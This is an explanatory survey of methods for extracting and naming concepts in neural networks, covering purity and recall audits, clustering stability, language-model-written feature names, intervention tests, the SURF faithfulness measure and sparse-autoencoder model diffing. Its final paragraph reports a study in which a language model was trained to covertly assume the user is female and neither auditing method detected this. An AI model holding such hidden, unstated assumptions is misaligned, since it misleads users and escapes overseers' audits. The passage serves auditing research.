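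This is possible because the algorithms search for errors. Suppose a network detects 70% of giraffes, and also 70% of the giraffes in 200 photographs taken through a fence. It misses 60 of the fenced giraffes, and an algorithm could return 20 of these as a group. Someone who sees this group will naturally blame the fence. The group has a purity of 1.00 for "behind a fence", but the person cannot see the 140 fenced giraffes that the network detected. Several students asked for more images, and one wanted to retrieve others from the dataset to check the description.

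Three students described each group. For Domino and PlaneSpot, the three descriptions were equivalent for only 25% of the groups and all different for 30%. This is much less agreement than in ACE's tests, probably in part because whole photographs have more properties to describe than segments do, and because a hypothesis is more specific than a single word.

The study was small, and it could not check descriptions that matched too few photographs. It also tested claims about errors rather than about what a layer represents. Its main result should still apply to other extracted groups whenever the method selects members for a property the description leaves out.

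### Long lists of concepts

A tool can also give people more concepts than they can handle. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed ten photographs each to 125 people recruited online. Some participants received a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which were present. A formula used these marks to calculate a score for each of four kinds of scene, and the participants chose the scene they thought the network had predicted. Another group saw ten example photographs of each scene instead of concepts.

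| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Network's prediction identified | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example photographs | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

The second column gives the share of the concepts in a photograph that people marked as present. With 32 concepts, they missed over 40%, so a dataset labelled by giving annotators a long checklist may lack labels for many concepts that are present.

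For the concept lists, the third column shows how often the scene that scored highest on participants' marks matched the network's prediction. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which correct marks would give that prediction. Someone who marked every concept correctly would therefore have scored 100%, so the drop to about 64% comes from mistakes in recognising concepts.

The 4.8-point advantage of 8 concepts over examples (64.8% against 60.0%) may be due to chance. The standard deviations were 23.9 and 30.2 points. If these describe differences between people and the four groups were about equal in size, the uncertainty in the gap is about 7 points. When people were asked how many concepts they would like, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64.

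### When a language model writes the names

Autoencoders can have hundreds of thousands of parts, too many for people to read, so language models now name many of them. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) used GPT5-mini to write a short explanation of each of 36,864 parts from the small language model SmolLM2, based on the 16 contexts with the highest activations for that part. Their tool, Concept Explorer, arranges the parts on a map with several levels of detail, so a person can start with a broad region such as punctuation and move down to a rare part for dashes. Users can also add notes and merge regions.

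The map places parts according to their descriptions rather than their activations. Two parts with similar descriptions appear close together even if they are never active on the same text, and a wrong description puts a part in the wrong region. The search in ConceptViz has the same weakness, because a part with a poor name may never appear in the results. Misnaming a group in Bäuerle and colleagues' viewer does not move the group, but in these newer tools a wrong name also affects what people find.

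A language model applies the same instructions to every part and does not get tired, but it works from the same kind of evidence as a person. If it sees only the top examples from one collection, it could presumably find a meaning for Bolukbasi and colleagues' random directions too. The instructions may encourage this. Marcílio-Jr and Eler ask the model for a short description of "the meaning of the neuron", which implies that there is one. One of the resulting descriptions lists file extensions, command keywords, abbreviations and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal", and sums them up as short labels or identifiers, where a person might have reported no pattern.

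Automatic names can also pick up traces of the naming procedure. The prompt put double angle brackets around the word on which a part was active, and several descriptions mention such brackets as if they belonged to the original text. One refers to words "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup", and one cluster on the map includes placeholder markers of this kind. Some of these brackets may have been in the texts, but they more likely came from the prompt, and someone who reads only the names would not know that.

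A single automatic name also hides ambiguity. When Johnson and colleagues' three students described the same group in three different ways, their disagreement suggested that the group had no obvious meaning. A researcher who reads one fluent sentence from a language model can't see such disagreement without asking for several descriptions based on different examples and comparing them.

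## Checking a group before relying on it

The name of an extracted group, whether a person or a language model wrote it, is a hypothesis about what the members share. Testing it mostly involves ordinary sampling. A researcher writes down the proposed concept, estimates purity and recall, repeats the clustering on other data and with other settings, and tries new examples. Showing that the network relies on the concept also requires intervening in the network.

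### An audit of one group

The written definition should be precise enough for someone else to apply. "Person holding a fish" doesn't settle whether an angler standing next to a fish on a table counts, and a labeller who decides such cases while looking at the group may well choose whichever answer makes the group look purer. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) add in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that researchers should not test a description on the data they used to write it. A name chosen after seeing the 20 most typical members will fit those 20, so estimating purity requires a fresh random sample.

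Suppose a collection has 10,000 images and one group contains 200 of them. A researcher randomly draws 50 images from the group and 500 from outside it, mixes them, and gives them to a labeller who does not know which are which.

| | In the group | Outside the group |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 200 | 9,800 |
| Images checked | 50 | 500 |
| Checked images that show the concept | 45 | 10 |
| Estimated total that show the concept | 180 | 196 |

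The purity is 45 / 50 = 0.90, with a 95% interval of about 0.79 to 0.96. The recall is about 180 / (180 + 196) = 0.48. The interval for the share of images outside the group that show the concept is 1.1% to 3.6%, or 107 to 357 missed images. If the purity is exactly 0.90, the recall is therefore between about 0.34 and 0.63.

This group misses about half of the examples in the collection, even though 90% of its images are correct. Only 2% of the images outside the group are examples, but there are so many images there that this 2% is about as many examples as the group contains. Someone who only scrolled through the group might assume that it held nearly all of them.

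Extra labels are therefore most useful outside the group. If the researcher checked 2,000 outside images and still found the concept in 2%, the interval for recall would narrow to about 0.40 to 0.56. Checking more of the images close to the group also helps, because missed examples are more likely there. Suppose the researcher checks 250 of the nearest 1,000 images and finds 40 examples, then checks 250 of the other 8,800 and finds one. Scaling up each result gives an estimate of 160 + 35 = 195 missed images. The standard error is about 42, instead of 61, for the same number of labels.

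Rare concepts are harder to check. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) simulated a concept present in one in 1,000 inputs and found that estimating recall took far more data than estimating purity. A collection of 10,000 images would contain about ten examples of such a concept, and a random sample of 500 images from outside the group would probably include none of them.

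Purity and recall also help detect different mistakes in a group's name. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to two dogs and a cat but not to a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The name "animal" is too broad, with a purity of 1 but a recall of 0.5, while "dog" is too narrow, with a purity of 0.67 and a recall of 1. Of the three names they consider, only "pet" scores 1 on both measures.

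Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 measures of how well a description fits by removing half of a concept's labels or adding extra ones. A sound measure should give a worse score in both cases, but only five, including F1, did so reliably. Perhaps the most common check, showing people the inputs with the highest values and asking whether the description fits, failed because it measures only purity. The group in the audit has an F1 of about 0.63.

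### Repeating the clustering

A group that appears in only one sample of images is poor evidence of a concept. R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling* describes a function that checks each group separately. It resamples the data many times, clusters each new sample, finds the group in each that is most similar to the original, and averages the similarities. Similarity is measured with the Jaccard index, the number of inputs in both groups divided by the number in either. If 120 of the original group's images are in the new sample, and the most similar new group has 110 images, 100 of them from the original group, the index is 100 / (120 + 110 − 100) = 0.77.

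Researchers also use stability to choose the number of groups. As von Luxburg explains in *Clustering stability* (2010), they cluster many altered versions of the data and measure how much the results disagree. Suppose the data form four clumps at the corners of a square. With four groups, k-means finds the same clumps nearly every time. With two groups, it sometimes splits the square horizontally and sometimes vertically, and with five it splits one clump, but not always the same one. Disagreement tends to increase with the number of groups even if the data have no clumps, so some researchers compare the disagreement with that for scrambled data.

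A stable grouping can still be wrong. Von Luxburg describes data with three clumps, two of which are close together. K-means with two groups merges the close pair in every sample, so the result is perfectly stable even though there are too few groups. Similarly, if a layer places zebras near horses and far from trucks, every resample will group zebras with horses. If grass affects the activations more than stripes do, every resample will divide the images by grass, and a researcher who has named one of the groups "striped" will find it very stable.

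Resampling cannot reveal a fault that all the samples share, as with repeated TCAV runs. Von Luxburg's theoretical results also apply to roughly ten groups rather than a hundred, and many concept-extraction methods produce far more.

Changing the settings tests whether a group depends on them, which resampling can't do because it keeps them fixed. For example, Bäuerle and colleagues' groups for white backgrounds depended on how the researchers summarised each unit's grid, and resampling with only one summary method would not have revealed this.

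The name given to a group or unit can be unstable even if the group or unit itself is fixed. Yan and colleagues resample a set of labelled images 100 times, choose the best-matching concept each time, and report the most frequent concepts that together account for at least 95 of the runs. If this set contains several different concepts, that suggests the data do not determine the name. They prove that the set contains the right concept with a certain probability, provided that the concept is on the list of candidates and matches the unit better than every other candidate by some margin. If "person holding a fish" is not on the list, for example, the method may choose "fish" in every run. The proof also assumes that the 100 runs are independent, although they all reuse the same images.

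### New examples and independent labels

New examples can expose errors missed in the original collection. For a group named "striped", useful examples include striped cushions indoors and plain horses on grass. The researcher needs a rule for deciding whether a new image belongs to the group. K-means assigns it to the group with the nearest centre. Other algorithms may need a classifier trained on the existing groups, and von Luxburg notes that it is not obvious what bias this introduces.

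In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features of a sparse autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2. For each feature, another language model read 15 texts that activated the feature and wrote ten similar ones. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate the feature. It is a kind of recall, but measuring it does not require searching a large collection for rare examples.

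Of 1,347 parts with clear meanings according to an automatic score, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts and 23 to at most a fifth. Poor texts do not explain this, because when people compared new texts that had failed to activate a part with texts that did activate it, they rated 79% of the failures as indistinguishable, versus 83% of real activating texts. These 82 parts were only about 6% of the total, but Tian and colleagues had left out parts that were rarely active or did not respond to shortened texts. This removed almost four fifths of their original sample, so the share among all parts could be quite different.

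A researcher can also test a group with a labelled set, for example by computing a concept direction from images labelled "striped" and checking whether the group's members score higher along it than other images do. Bäuerle and colleagues suggest testing groups with TCAV, which would also indicate whether the concept affects a class score.

The two methods are not independent if they use the same images. Suppose 90% of the fish photographs in a collection show a person, but only 10% of the reference examples do. Clustering may then produce a group of people holding fish, which someone names "fish". If the vectors for fish and for people are perpendicular and of length 1, subtracting the reference average from the average for images labelled "fish" gives the fish vector plus 0.8 times the person vector. This direction has a cosine of 0.78 with the fish vector and 0.62 with the person vector.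 The group's members will score highly along it and the TCAV score for tench may also be high, even if the network recognises tench only by the person holding the fish.

ACE uses the group itself as the set of positive examples. This makes agreement even less informative, because the direction then contains whatever the members share. A better test uses photographs from another source, some of fish under water and others of people without fish.

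### Intervening in the network

To find out whether the later layers use a concept, a researcher has to change the concept and see whether the output changes. The researcher can edit the input, for example by painting over a zebra's stripes, and compare the effect with painting over an equally large area without stripes. The researcher can also change the activation directly.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) gives two reasons to distrust tests that delete a concept. First, nobody knows exactly how to delete one. Setting a value to zero or covering pixels with grey may leave some of the concept in place or alter other concepts too. Second, the change can produce an input or activation unlike any that the network normally processes, so the network's response may have little to do with how it handles ordinary inputs.

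A failed intervention is also ambiguous. If two units respond to ceilings, switching off one may have no effect even though the network uses information about ceilings.

Successful interventions need to be compared with a random control. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on language model activations while keeping some components random. These autoencoders scored 0.73 on a test of whether changing parts produces precise, targeted edits, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. They also scored close to the fully trained ones on how easy the parts were to interpret (0.87 compared with 0.90) and how well individual parts matched known concepts (0.69 compared with 0.72).

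One of these controls was not fully random, because training could change each direction as long as it kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction within that limit can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to the starting point, so the autoencoder could have learned a good deal. Even so, the results show that passing an intervention test is weak evidence that a method has found the network's own concepts, unless a random alternative clearly does worse.

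### Whether the concepts reproduce the output

Kumar and Ahuja propose a stricter test, which is whether someone could recompute the network's output from the extracted concepts. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), multiplies the amount of each concept in an input by its importance for a class and adds up the results:

estimated score for class *i* = sum over concepts of (importance for class *i* × amount in the input)

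If an image contains 2 units of stripes and 1 unit of grass, with importances of 3 and 0.5 for zebra, the estimated zebra score is 6.5. SURF compares these estimates with the network's real scores. It then turns both into probabilities, *p̂ᵢ* and *pᵢ*, and calculates

error = ½ × sum over classes of |*pᵢ* − *p̂ᵢ*|,

which is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

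Kumar and Ahuja first checked the measure on explanations whose quality they knew. A perfect explanation, taken from the network's final weights, had an error of 0. Randomizing the importances raised the error to 0.862, and randomizing the directions as well raised it to 0.883. An older measure, based on Yeh and colleagues' completeness score, failed this check. One version gave an error of 0.865 for the perfect explanation and 0.125 for the fully random one. The extra network trained for this measure can apparently compensate for meaningless concepts.

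The main benchmark used a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs of objects, with five concepts per class. Besides methods already discussed, it included MCD, which represents a concept by several directions, and ICE and CDISCO, which factorise the activations.

| Method | Error in the probabilities | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD (Grobrügge and colleagues) | 0.384 | 99.7% |
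| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP (Yeh and colleagues) | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the network. They say this is partly because some methods look for a class's concepts only in images of that class, so the concept amounts are unreliable for all other images. Adding concepts improved MCD and HU-MCD until they levelled off, but several other methods improved little or got worse. In a separate test on estimating people's ages from photographs, the autoencoder's estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average.

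The errors may matter less for some purposes than their size suggests. ICE identified the network's top class almost every time despite an error of 0.628. If the network is nearly certain of a class, that error means the explanation gives the class a probability of only about 0.37. Multiplying all the importances by the same number could change this probability without changing the order of the classes, so part of the error may be due to scale alone. But such an explanation is not a reliable guide to how confident the network is or which class came second.

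SURF also applies only to groups from the last layer before the class scores, because the computation from earlier layers to the scores is not a simple sum.

### Which conclusions tolerate which errors

The claim that *some structure exists* requires the least evidence. Even at the lower limit for purity, the audited group contains about 157 images that show the concept, so the collection has many such images and the layer gives many of them similar activations. This conclusion holds even though the group misses 196 other images that show the concept.

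The lack of a group for a concept is poor evidence that the concept is absent, because the clustering may have split the concept across several groups or left its examples ungrouped. To check whether the collection contains the concept, a researcher has to sample the images. If a random sample of 500 contains no examples, the concept probably appears in less than 0.6% of the collection, which could still be up to about 60 of 10,000 images. Testing whether the layer represents the concept is a separate task that requires labelled examples and a classifier.

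Both kinds of error affect estimates of how much a concept matters. Suppose removing the stripes lowers the zebra score by an average of 0.5 for the 180 striped images in the audited group, but by 0.1 for the 196 outside it. The average over all striped images is about 0.29, so a researcher who measured only those in the group would overestimate the effect by more than two thirds. A difference like this is plausible because the group probably contains the images with the most conspicuous stripes.

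To show that a model is free of a fault, a group must include nearly every example of the concept. A network that classifies all 180 striped images in the group correctly could still get the other 196 wrong. Those images are outside the group because their activations are different, so the network is also most likely to behave differently on them. Even an exact group would cover only one concept in one collection, and the fault might involve something nobody thought to name.

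### Using autoencoders to discover unknown concepts

Errors matter least when searching for new ideas, and Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, base their case for sparse autoencoders on this use. Large evaluations had found that autoencoders did worse than simple methods at detecting a given concept, as in 113 yes-or-no tasks tested by Kantamneni and colleagues, and at making a model write about a given concept, where simply asking it worked better. Peng and colleagues point out that in both tasks the researcher already knows the concept. They argue that autoencoders are most useful when the researcher is trying to find the concept, such as which properties of a headline attract readers.

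An autoencoder provides a long but manageable list of candidates, and the researcher selects those that predict the outcome. Once a candidate has a name, people or a language model can label the headlines directly, so the autoencoder's activations are no longer needed. If a part for "surprise" misses half of the surprising headlines, the new labels will correct this, but someone using the part as a detector would miss those headlines. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes that autoencoders do poorly with known concepts, and argues that they can beat simple baselines at steering a model's text. This is compatible with the view of Peng and colleagues, who claim only that failures with known concepts are weak evidence about discovery.

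Their argument is sound for the candidates on the list, because checking them exposes the false ones. But checking does not reveal concepts that the autoencoder missed. There is also limited evidence that such methods discover new concepts. Beattie and colleagues, who cite the argument with approval, tested their method only by rediscovering known concepts and left the search for unknown ones to future work.

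*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge because it tests autoencoders on discovery itself. The task was to find unknown differences between two language models from their answers to the same 1,000 prompts. In the simple method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and clustering then grouped similar ones. The alternative passed the answers through a separate model with an autoencoder and picked the parts of the autoencoder whose activity differed most. In three comparisons, the differences that the two methods proposed were about equally accurate on new prompts, applied about equally often, and were rated about equally interesting.

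The simple method's proposals were usually more general. When a new version of Gemini used more tables, the simple method reported the tables, while the autoencoder method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. Only the simple method detected that one model's answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reported that autoencoders' proposals held up more often than language models' proposals when the task was to compare several models at once. In its other comparisons, the methods did about equally well. The two studies are therefore compatible, and autoencoders may still have an advantage in more complex comparisons.

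Researchers had trained one of the models in Kempf and colleagues' study to assume, without saying so, that the user was female, and neither method found this. The assumption rarely showed in the model's answers, so no method that reads only answers could have found it reliably. An autoencoder trained on the model's own activations might have found it. Peng and colleagues' examples include research of this kind, which a baseline that reads only text cannot replace. Kempf and colleagues say that the methods are not ready to serve as safety audits on their own, and that their evaluation cannot show which differences both methods missed.
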